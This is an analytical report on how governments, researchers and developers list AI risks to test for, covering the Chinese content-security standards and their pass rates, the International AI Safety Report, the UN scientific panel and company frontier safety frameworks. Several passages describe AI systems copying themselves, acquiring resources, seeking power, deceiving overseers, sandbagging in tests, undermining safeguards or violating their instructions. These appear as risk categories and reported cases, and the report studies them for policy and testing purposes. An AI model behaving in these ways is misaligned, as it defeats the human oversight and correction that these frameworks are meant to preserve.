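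NIST also gives no numerical threshold. It suggests that organisations set minimum standards for approving a release, but the tags on that action do not include bias. Someone still has to decide whether a gap of 14 points, or of three, is acceptable.

That decision requires a baseline. NIST notes in a footnote that people disagree about when a difference between groups counts as a harm, so it highlights unambiguous cases, in which a person ends up worse off than with no AI system. If the gap was 20 points under the employer's human recruiters, the model has narrowed it, and this is not one of those cases. An applicant from group B could still fairly object that the employer has automated an old injustice, even if the gap is now smaller.

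Finally, the tester has to decide which risks to test first. NIST says organisations may wish to allocate resources according to severity and likelihood, but it doesn't estimate either for its 12 risks. The right order also depends on what the system is used for. Bias in shortlisting job applicants is urgent for a company that sells recruitment software, and much less so for one that sells a tool for finding errors in code.

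### Do catalogues direct any testing?

Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that a taxonomy that nobody can turn into tests "functions as a glossary, rather than an audit methodology". The bias example largely supports this claim. NIST at least recommends measures, but a developer could adopt either catalogue in full without testing anything.

Their own audit method links each risk in the Eticas taxonomy to as many as 18 outside frameworks, including the NIST and MIT catalogues. For example, they used published benchmark results to grade the leak of personal information in GPT-4. That risk exactly matches the MIT subdomain on privacy and closely matches NIST's entry, so an auditor can run one test and report the result under several headings. The catalogues supplied only the shared labels, not the test or the severity scale. The example shows that auditors can use the catalogues this way,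 but it comes from a firm's account of its own product and doesn't show how common the practice is.

There is even less evidence from test suites. LatticeFlow AI lists NIST's profile among the frameworks in its catalogue, but the entry contains no risks, controls or evaluations. One vendor's unfinished page is weak evidence about the industry, though it illustrates how much work remains after naming the profile's 12 risks.

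According to Kobie, in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, the MIT team had planned to have outside experts rank the risks, and then to check developers' public documents against the ranking. The March 2026 paper still has no estimates of likelihood or severity and calls for future research to supply them. The project has instead widened its scope. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, describe a tool that combines the catalogued risks with governance documents and records of real incidents. Incident records could eventually help set priorities, at least for harms that have already happened.

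Slattery and colleagues suggest a more modest use of the 24 subdomains, as a checklist. This works well for finding gaps. For example, a reader who compares the MIT taxonomy with California's definition and the EU's four compulsory risks can quickly see that neither list has an entry for multi-agent risks. A developer that tests each model alone could therefore satisfy both lists without ever seeing what happens when thousands of copies trade or negotiate with one another. The UK institute's work on interacting agents that might destabilise markets suggests that this gap matters.

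A checklist can't establish that an omission is a mistake. California's definition also leaves out environmental harm, probably because legislators wanted a law about sudden disasters. The MIT catalogue can't reveal a danger that none of its 74 sources mentions.

It is also less detailed about the most serious harms than about many social ones. It divides social, economic and environmental effects into six subdomains but puts cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous weapons in a single entry. A safety team could tick that entry after testing only whether its model can hack. It couldn't do this with the EU's list, which has separate entries for CBRN and cyber offence. A sensible developer would therefore take its detailed tests from the short lists and use a broad catalogue to look for risks those lists leave out.

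The catalogues could be most useful in the EU Code's open search. The Code does not expressly require a company to list the risks it considered and rejected. The AI Office could ask each signatory to explain, in a sentence or two each, why it had dropped any of MIT's 24 subdomains. This would take a signatory perhaps a few days, and the office would then know which rejections to question.

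## Chinese risk taxonomies from content security to frontier risk

China has a list of AI risks with pass marks, unlike the NIST and MIT catalogues, which name many harms but set no pass marks. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public is expected to test it against 31 named risks, all of them faults in the model's answers or its training data. Later Chinese documents also cover weapons and loss of control, but they don't set tests of this kind.

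### The 2023 measures and the 31 risks

On 10 July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other central government bodies issued rules for public generative AI services, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Under Article 4 of the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must not, among other things, use AI for unfair competition, endanger other people's physical or mental health, or infringe their privacy or reputation. They must also take steps to make answers more accurate and reliable.

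Article 17 of the measures calls for a security assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003, sets the standard for it, according to SESEC, a project that seconds a European standards expert to China. The document comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC. Providers must register, or *file*, their services with the authorities and submit a report of the assessment when they do.

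The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) followed as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, and took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 2024 list almost word for word. Its drafters include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and some of the companies that have to take the test, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

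| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power; harming the national image; promoting terrorism; false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
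| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health; defamation; infringing privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine, finance or counselling | 20 |

The five categories contain 31 entries, but four are catch-all clauses, such as "other types of discriminatory content", so the list names 27 specific risks. The last category applies to services with higher safety requirements, which include critical infrastructure and automatic control as well as the examples in the table.

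### From the list to a pass rate

The standard applies the list to training data, before the model is built. A provider samples each data source before collecting from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the content contains any of the 29 risks in the first four categories. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of those risks. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must pass.

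The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test the finished model and updates it at least once a month. The minimums in the table total 1,130 questions, including 850 on political content or discrimination. The provider can distribute the remaining 870 of the 2,000 as it likes.

Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank at random, and people judge the model's answers. Software checks the answers to a second draw of at least 1,000 questions by looking for keywords or using a *classification model*, a program trained to sort text into categories. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must pass in each check. The 2024 document had separate keyword and classification-model checks, with the same pass mark.

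A model could get a perfect score by refusing to answer anything. To prevent this, the standard adds two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one with questions the model should refuse and one with questions it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. In a draw of 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include ones on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A specialised model, such as one for engineering drawings, can skip topics outside its field, but the provider then moves those topics to the bank of questions the model should refuse.

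These figures make the Chinese test far more specific than anything in the EU Code or the US state laws. A small company with no safety researchers can read the standard and know how many questions to write. But the 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together, and no risk has its own.

Suppose a provider's bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them on gender discrimination. A draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of these. If the model gives a discriminatory answer to every one and answers everything else well, it scores about 97.5% and passes easily. It could fail every question on three risks with 50 questions each and still score about 92.5%. For a risk with only 20 questions, such as privacy, failing every question lowers the score by about one percentage point.

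The test also counts bad answers without measuring their severity. An answer that insults people from one province and an answer that helps someone poison a reservoir each count as one failure. The second probably falls under endangering health or promoting terrorism, since the list has no entry for weapons. The test can show that a model usually declines to give such help, but not how much that help would benefit an attacker, which an uplift study would measure.

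Providers have a good deal of control over the result. Under the 2024 document, they could do the assessment themselves or hire an outside agency, and in either case they wrote the questions. The company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts had to sign an in-house report. A company that failed some requirements could still report partial compliance if it explained why. In a note to its English translation of the standard, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and the speed at which they release new models.

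The 2024 document did mention more extreme dangers. A paragraph in chapter 4 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on malware and on biological and chemical weapons. But the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, and none of these dangers had its own entry among the 31 risks. A provider could therefore file a complete report without testing for any of them. The 2025 standard omits the paragraph.

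### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Frontier risks are more prominent in a separate document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*. TC260 published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, the second jointly with CNCERT-CC, China's computer emergency response centre. Both organisations work under the CAC.

Version 1.0 of the framework had two classes of risk, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. *Inherent risks* come from the technology, such as flawed algorithms or insecure data, and *application risks* come from its use. Version 2.0 adds *derivative risks*, the wider effects of large-scale adoption, including job losses, energy use and threats to education. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article, attributes all three classes to version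 1.0. SESEC's account is more convincing because it compares the structure of the two versions and lists the third class among the main changes.

As Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out, the framework sorts risks by source, whereas most lists sort them by type of harm. This helps engineers see which part of a system to fix. But it makes it harder for a tester to find all the risks related to, for example, discrimination, because biased training data is classed as an inherent risk and the amplification of bias across society as a derivative one.

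*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0's treatment of catastrophic risk as deeper than version 1.0's. Geopolitechs lists weapons knowledge and AI beyond human control under version 1.0 as well, so version 2.0 probably developed these subjects rather than introducing them.

According to the passage on weapons, developers train models on very broad collections of text, which include basic theory about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. *Retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a model looks up documents while it answers, adds to this knowledge. The stated risk is that, without effective controls, extremists could learn to design, make and use such weapons, and existing systems of arms control would stop working. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reproduces this wording,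 which lists missiles where the Western term CBRN lists radiological weapons. Sheehan and Singer mention keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data as one of the countermeasures.

Filtering hazardous documents out of the training data would be easy to inspect, because an auditor can search the dataset for documents on nerve agents. It would be less effective if the model could work out the missing steps from ordinary chemistry or retrieve the documents later. Only a test of the finished model would show whether the filtering had worked.

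The text on loss of control that Tsinghua CISS quotes says a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence can't be ruled out. An AI system might then acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. The framework proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A new appendix on trustworthy AI calls for human control at critical stages, so that people still make the final decisions.

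Parts of this description would be fairly easy to test. For example, the UK institute already measures whether a model can copy itself across the internet. But there is no accepted test for self-awareness, and a model could escape its developer's control without being self-aware.

Version 2.0 also contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. A flaw in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. Version 2.0 proposes only that developers should assess more thoroughly how flaws spread, which is a limited response for a country whose companies publish many of the leading open models.

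Version 2.0 lists nearly 30 risks and offers five grades, from "low" to "extremely serious", to help regulators decide which matter most. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme high-level and a little bureaucratic, and the framework leaves each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

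### Binding rules, standards and guidance

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | July 2023 | Binding on services offered to the public |
| TC260-003 | February 2024 | Technical document that sets out the assessment for filing |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 and 2.0 | September 2024 and September 2025 | Guidance |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework | July 2025 | Voluntary |
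| GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | In effect September 2025 | Mandatory standard |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect November 2025 | Recommended standard that supports filing |
| Rules on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Binding |

The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, unlike the mandatory labelling standard, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. In practice, the 31 risks are more binding than "recommended" suggests. The interim measures require the assessment, and TC260-003 calls its contents basic requirements that providers must follow. A company could in theory demonstrate safety in another way, and the 2024 document allowed different measures with the same effect, but the company would have to prove that they worked.

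Guidance can also turn into rules fairly quickly. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 four months after releasing the framework. By October 2025, the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect. Sheehan and Singer therefore read version 2.0 mainly as a plan for Chinese officials and companies, even though TC260 released it in English too.

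Emotional dependence on chatbots is a recent example of a risk that moved from guidance into regulation. Version 2.0 of the framework warned in September 2025 that people might become emotionally dependent on AI through "anthropomorphic interaction". That December, the CAC published draft rules for services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene in cases of addiction or extreme distress. Rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. Emotional dependence is not among the 31 risks, although the entry on physical and mental health could cover some cases.

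### Social stability and the charge of censorship

The rules state the official reasons for starting with content. Article 1 of the interim measures, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, lists their purposes as promoting the healthy development of generative AI, safeguarding national security and the public interest, and protecting the rights of citizens and organisations. The 2025 standard mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. Thus the closest scrutiny depends on a service's possible influence on the public, not on the computing power behind it.

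Some of this reasoning would be familiar outside China. A chatbot with 100 million users can already spread a false rumour or an ethnic slur very widely, whereas nobody knows when a model might escape its developer. The nine entries on discrimination also give Chinese developers a more definite duty to test for bias than the EU Code gives its signatories.

CSET nonetheless considers part of the scheme to be censorship. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of a draft companion standard on labelling training data, CSET writes that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which makes it easier to group protection from harm with protection of the state.

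The wording of the list supports CSET's criticism. "Harming the national image" has no exception for true statements, so an accurate answer about how many people died in a famine that government policy helped to cause could count as a failure. Providers can't rely on refusals either, because the model is allowed to refuse very few of the Chinese history questions in the bank of questions it should answer. The provider's safest course is to train the model to give an officially acceptable account. TC260's 2024 document states this aim openly and calls on providers to guide models towards "positive" content.

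Censorship explains only part of the list, however. Eight of the 31 risks fall in the category on socialist core values, and those eight include terrorism and the promotion of violence. But the standard's keyword requirements are strictest for this category. A provider must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and testing, and update it at least weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks and at least 100 for each form of discrimination, while the standard sets no minimum for privacy, health or commercial harm. Sheehan and Singer likewise conclude that China's binding AI rules have mainly been motivated by control of politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

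A high score on this test may therefore mean that a model avoids slurs and dangerous advice, or that it avoids embarrassing the government, and the overall pass rate doesn't separate the two. Foreign buyers of a Chinese model would need the results for each risk, which the standard doesn't require the provider to publish.

### How far Chinese developers test for frontier risks

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. In a commentary reported by China Daily, a state newspaper, he wrote that AI must remain under human control and that developers must guard against runaway risks to human survival. Such statements show that extreme risks are now a respectable subject in Chinese policy, but not that companies test for them.

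The most detailed Chinese scheme for such tests comes from outside the regulators. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It uses two kinds of threshold. A *yellow line* is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. A *red line* marks an intolerable risk, at which the developer should suspend development or deployment.

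The laboratory also applied the scheme to recent models in a report from the same month, which covers seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

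These results show that Chinese researchers can run frontier tests and that they chose much the same dangers as the EU's drafters. The laboratory ran the tests itself, so the results aren't evidence that Chinese companies run such tests before releasing a model. The tested models are also more than a year old, so the reassuring results on cyberattack have little bearing on current models.

Evidence about the companies is weaker. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names twelve companies that have published a frontier safety policy, including one from South Korea and one from the United Arab Emirates, but none from mainland China. A company may test in private, and METR's count would not include a filing report that stays with the regulator. Still, the 2025 standard neither requires nor recommends such tests, and a developer under pressure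 to release quickly has little reason to add them.

Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the US system, although it was growing and the party was investing in it. Some of the public evidence on Chinese models now comes from abroad, including the UK institute's cyber evaluation of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If TC260 wanted Chinese developers to produce such evidence, it could add weapons, cyberattack and loss of control to the national standard, each with its own pass mark. A shared pass mark of 90% would not screen out dangerous models, because a model that gave working instructions for a nerve agent once in 1,000 answers would score 99.9%.

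## The International AI Safety Report and its influence on testing

China, the EU and the UK test AI models for quite different risks, but each nominated an expert to advise on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence. The report has no legal force, but its sections on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control match the four risks that the EU Code requires developers to assess, which suggests that the report may influence what others test for.

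### Who commissions and writes it

Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, proposed the report a week before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In a speech published by the UK government (2023), he said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, had inspired the idea. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at the summit agreed to support the report, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it.

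The 30 countries invited to the summit can each nominate a member of an advisory panel, as can the EU, the UN and the OECD. Some choose academics and others choose officials. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office as the EU nominee and Saif Khan of the Commerce Department as the US nominee. The panel list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the same countries but omits the United States.

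Panel members give technical feedback, but the independent writers decide on the content and Bengio has final responsibility. Companies also comment on drafts, and in 2026 these included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models, helps to organise the review by providing the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, but it doesn't control the findings.

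The *International AI Safety Report* is not allowed to recommend specific policies, and its 2026 edition warns that including a risk doesn't necessarily mean it is likely, severe or in need of government action. The report therefore can't require a test or set a threshold. Its sponsors still wanted it to have some effect. The UK government (2023) announced that the report would set out priority areas for further research, and its *International AI Safety Report* notice gives panel members the task of promoting the findings in their own countries. Australia's industry department, for example, presents the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on its website and names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, as the country's representative.

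### From 13 risks in 2025 to eight in 2026

| Group | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
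| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Bias | Dropped |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global AI research and development divide | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | Dropped |
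| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Not listed | Risks to human autonomy |

The International AI Safety Report dropped six items, added one and merged none. The research divide is poorer countries' dependence on the few that can afford to develop leading models. A single point of failure might be a flaw in one model that many banks and hospitals use. The new item on autonomy covers people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It includes evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of companion chatbot users become lonelier.

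The item on manipulation also became broader. In 2025 it mainly covered attempts to sway public opinion, for instance to affect an election. The 2026 version includes manipulation of individuals and influence that nobody intended, such as when a chatbot reinforces harmful beliefs because its developer optimised it to keep people talking.

The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risk" to mean the effects of widespread AI use across society and the economy. The AI Act defines the term differently, as a footnote in the 2026 edition notes. The report classes a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon as a malicious-use risk, while the Code treats it as a systemic risk. Job losses are a systemic risk in the report, but a company following the Code would first have to decide whether they meet the Act's definition.

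Earlier versions were meant to be broad. The principles in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) called for comprehensive coverage of risks within scope. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) included some forms of misuse that the evidence suggested might not be serious risks at the time. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the field's dominant approaches, called the main conclusions of the first full edition "quite comprehensive and informative".

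The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to *emerging risks*, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explains in his foreword that a rigorous review is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower scope would complement other work, including that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the topics left out. Presumably the same reasoning applies to the research divide and market concentration.

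Uncertainty doesn't fully explain which risks the report selected. The 2025 edition described scams, sexual images made without consent, unreliable answers, bias and privacy violations as well-established harms. The 2026 edition kept the first three and dropped bias and privacy violations. One possible reason is that better models make fake content more convincing. In one study cited in the 2026 edition, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speakers 80% of the time. But the 2025 edition also linked new privacy risks to recent advances, because more capable models were entering healthcare and workplace monitoring.

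### Common origin or influence?

The main risks were on other lists before the interim report appeared in May 2024, so the report can't be the source of those lists. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. Participants in a roundtable at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November discussed threats to biosecurity and cybersecurity (UK government, 2023). The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the same summit, with a remit that already covered the main misuse risks and loss of control. In March 2024, the European Parliament approved the AI Act, whose recital 110 lists most of the same dangers.

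A common origin explains the similarities better. In a single press release, the UK government announced both the report and a plan for governments to help test frontier models. The UK government (2023) added in a statement on the plan that governments would work towards shared testing methods. The same officials and researchers were discussing the same dangers, and they produced a review and a testing programme at the same time.

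The Code came later, in July 2025, so its drafters could have drawn on the report. They took account of "international approaches", which could include the report. The January 2025 edition and the Code share the headings "cyber offence" and "loss of control", but they define loss of control differently. In the report, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Code's definition has no such condition, so it also covers a loss of control that people could soon reverse. The Code also adds radiological and nuclear dangers to the report's biological and chemical ones.

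Several people worked on both the report and the Code. Bengio chaired the report and helped write the Code's safety chapter. Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the report's first edition, was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups, and Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser on both editions, chaired another. They could easily have carried ideas from one to the other without citing anything, but they would probably have brought the same views to the Code even without the report.

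The UK institute may influence the report, rather than the other way round. The institute's 2025 research agenda already included overreliance on AI and the effects of personal advice from chatbots, while human autonomy got its own heading in the report only in February 2026. The writers dropped bias from the report a year after Peter Kyle excluded it from the institute's work, but they had full discretion and gave a different reason, so the timing doesn't show that his decision affected them.

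The report draws on what companies do. The 2026 edition describes the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025, and uses developers' test results as evidence. Its influence on California is less clear. The first edition describes broad agreement on using marginal risk to judge open-weight models, and the state's working group emphasised the same idea, but both may have taken it from earlier research.

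A citation in a law or company policy would show that its drafters knew the report, but not that they would have left out cyberattack without it. A risk that appeared in the report first and on testing lists afterwards would be better evidence of influence. The research divide might have been an example, but it is not among the domains in California's law, the Code's compulsory list or the UK institute's agenda.

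The report has probably made existing lists of risks easier to defend. A regulator who wants to justify testing for biological weapons can cite a review whose advisers included experts nominated by China, the EU and many other governments. The report would also gain a more formal role in the EU if the AI Office endorsed it as a source for the Code's open search. Signatories would then have to consider its findings on human autonomy and jobs, although they could still decide that neither risk was systemic.

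### The UN's scientific panel

The report's influence on the UN panel is easier to document. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites the 2026 edition repeatedly, including for its account of how AI behaviour can diverge from human goals. It also uses the term *evidence dilemma*, which appeared in the first edition, for the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. However, the panel is not independent of the report. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least four other members, including Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, contributed to one or both editions of the International AI Safety Report.

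The UN General Assembly established the panel in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and they published their preliminary findings on 1 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) lists seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories;
- societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture;
- economic implications;
- security, systems and environmental implications;
- human rights, information and democracy;
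- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

These domains cover both benefits and risks, so they aren't a list of risks to test for. The security domain includes cyberattacks, deception by AI systems, loss of control and electronic waste, and the human rights domain includes surveillance and manipulation. The panel says it concentrates on some of the most pressing issues and does not try to cover every risk. The resolution that created the panel also excludes military uses of AI.

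The panel covers much of what the International AI Safety Report dropped in 2026, including bias, privacy, environmental damage, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries. So the division of labour Bengio intended is working reasonably well, as long as readers use both documents.

The panel's most useful arguments for testers are that evaluators should examine the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and that tests of one agent can't detect risks that emerge when many agents interact. The panel sets no benchmarks or thresholds. Like the International AI Safety Report, it is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, but it comes close to a recommendation when it calls for regulation of "the persuasion and manipulation of machinery itself". Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and it also plans shorter briefs on subjects such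 as child safety and the environment.

### What a review of evidence can and can't decide

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy research organisation, draws on the experience of climate change to argue that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action. Governments that disagree about regulation may still accept the same account of what a model can do. The International AI Safety Report's writers also have to defend their choices to reviewers from many countries, whereas a legislature can drop a risk to win votes.

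A review can also show which kind of test would be most useful. The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes an experiment in which people changed their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, compared with 9 points after talking to another person. It notes that evidence from real-world settings remains limited, so a testing institute could reasonably conclude that studying an actual campaign would be more informative than running another laboratory experiment.

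But evidence accumulates on the risks that people already test for, and there are no comparable results for untested ones. Developers test whether models can help with biological weapons, which gives the report results to summarise, and the resulting chapter gives developers a reason to keep testing. The 2025 edition cites a company's decision to raise its estimate of biological risk from "low" to "medium". The 2026 edition adds that several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out the models giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

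The first edition counts having "been influential in the scientific community" as one sign of a good source, which may add to the problem because it favours established fields over new ones. The United Nations panel also finds that evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from high-income, English-speaking settings. In its example from Tigrinya, a language with at least seven million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A hospital that relied on English-language tests would not have known about this error.

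This objection explains what the chapters say better than it explains which subjects they cover. The writers dropped bias as a subject when evidence of it was plentiful and growing, but kept loss of control, for which the evidence was much thinner. They chose the subjects by judging what matters at the frontier, and other experts could reasonably choose differently.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition, released in February, uses research published before December 2025 and concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control. By July 2026, the UN panel was describing a growing number of cases in which AI agents violated their instructions. These cases don't meet the report's definition of loss of control, but a tester who relied on the February conclusion could give the risk too little attention.

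## The risk lists developers set for themselves

Developers were choosing which dangers to test for before any law required them to, and the International AI Safety Report relies partly on their test results. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. These laws now influence which risks the companies list, most visibly in the case of manipulation.

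### The current lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three *tracked categories*: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI measures these capabilities whenever it releases a model that might reach a new threshold. It also has five *research categories*, which it studies but does not yet consider ready for tracking:

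- nuclear and radiological weapons;
- carrying out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction;
- surviving, self-copying and acquiring resources independently;
- *sandbagging*, or performing differently in tests than in real use;
- undermining the safeguards placed on the model.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattack, and harmful manipulation. A fourth domain combines automated AI research with *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The company identifies candidate risks using its own taxonomies, its staff's expertise and outside research. It then traces the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and sets a *critical capability level* at the minimum capability a model would need to follow one of those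 routes.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added lower thresholds, called *tracked capability levels*, for CBRN and for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation, but not for cyberattack or manipulation. A GovAI staff member's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the earlier warnings but finds the two CBRN levels hard to tell apart, because one refers to "significant" harm and the other to "severe" harm, and the company doesn't explain the difference. The reviewer also thinks the company could better justify the levels it chose.

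Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The original 2023 version set a level of protection for each level of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not provide the protection in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, relies more on *Risk Reports*, in which the company assesses the overall danger from its models. That version named the risks of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and automated research.

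Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta started with catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the capabilities that could cause them. xAI's framework of August 2025 divided risks into malicious use (chiefly weapons and cyberattacks) and loss of control. Neither company treated manipulation as a separate domain.

The nearest equivalent from a mainland Chinese developer is the voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models. Its tests covered manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattack and loss of control.

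### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI publishes five criteria, all of which a risk must meet to become a tracked category, and says they drew partly on Meta's framework. It does not publish a verdict on each criterion for each risk, so the verdicts in this table illustrate how its definitions work.

| Criterion | Cyberattack (tracked) | Persuasion (not tracked) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: someone can identify a causal path to severe harm | Yes. A model finds and exploits unknown flaws in industrial systems | Yes, but the path is longer. A campaign turns people against a vaccine, and some of them die |
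| Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Yes. Testers can count successful break-ins to well-defended systems | Partly. Experiments measure changes in belief but not the deaths that might follow |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes, if the attack disables several power grids | Possibly, in the worst cases |
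| Net new: nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Yes, if a small group can do what once took a state | Disputed. Propaganda is old, but cheap personal conversations with millions of people are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it | Yes. The power goes out immediately | Usually not. Opinions change slowly, and others can respond |

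Of the criteria, persuasion fits the last one least well. OpenAI is less specific in its own explanation, saying that its framework concentrates on severe harms as the company defines them and that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion.

Under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, a disaster can far exceed California's thresholds and still be too small for the company's tracked categories. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst dangers get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

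OpenAI seems to have applied the criteria more loosely to AI self-improvement. It calls the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, but describes the harm only as "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". Such consequences are no easier to measure than the effects of propaganda. OpenAI also mentions that a sudden acceleration in AI research could overwhelm its ability to control other risks, which is a better reason for tracking self-improvement.

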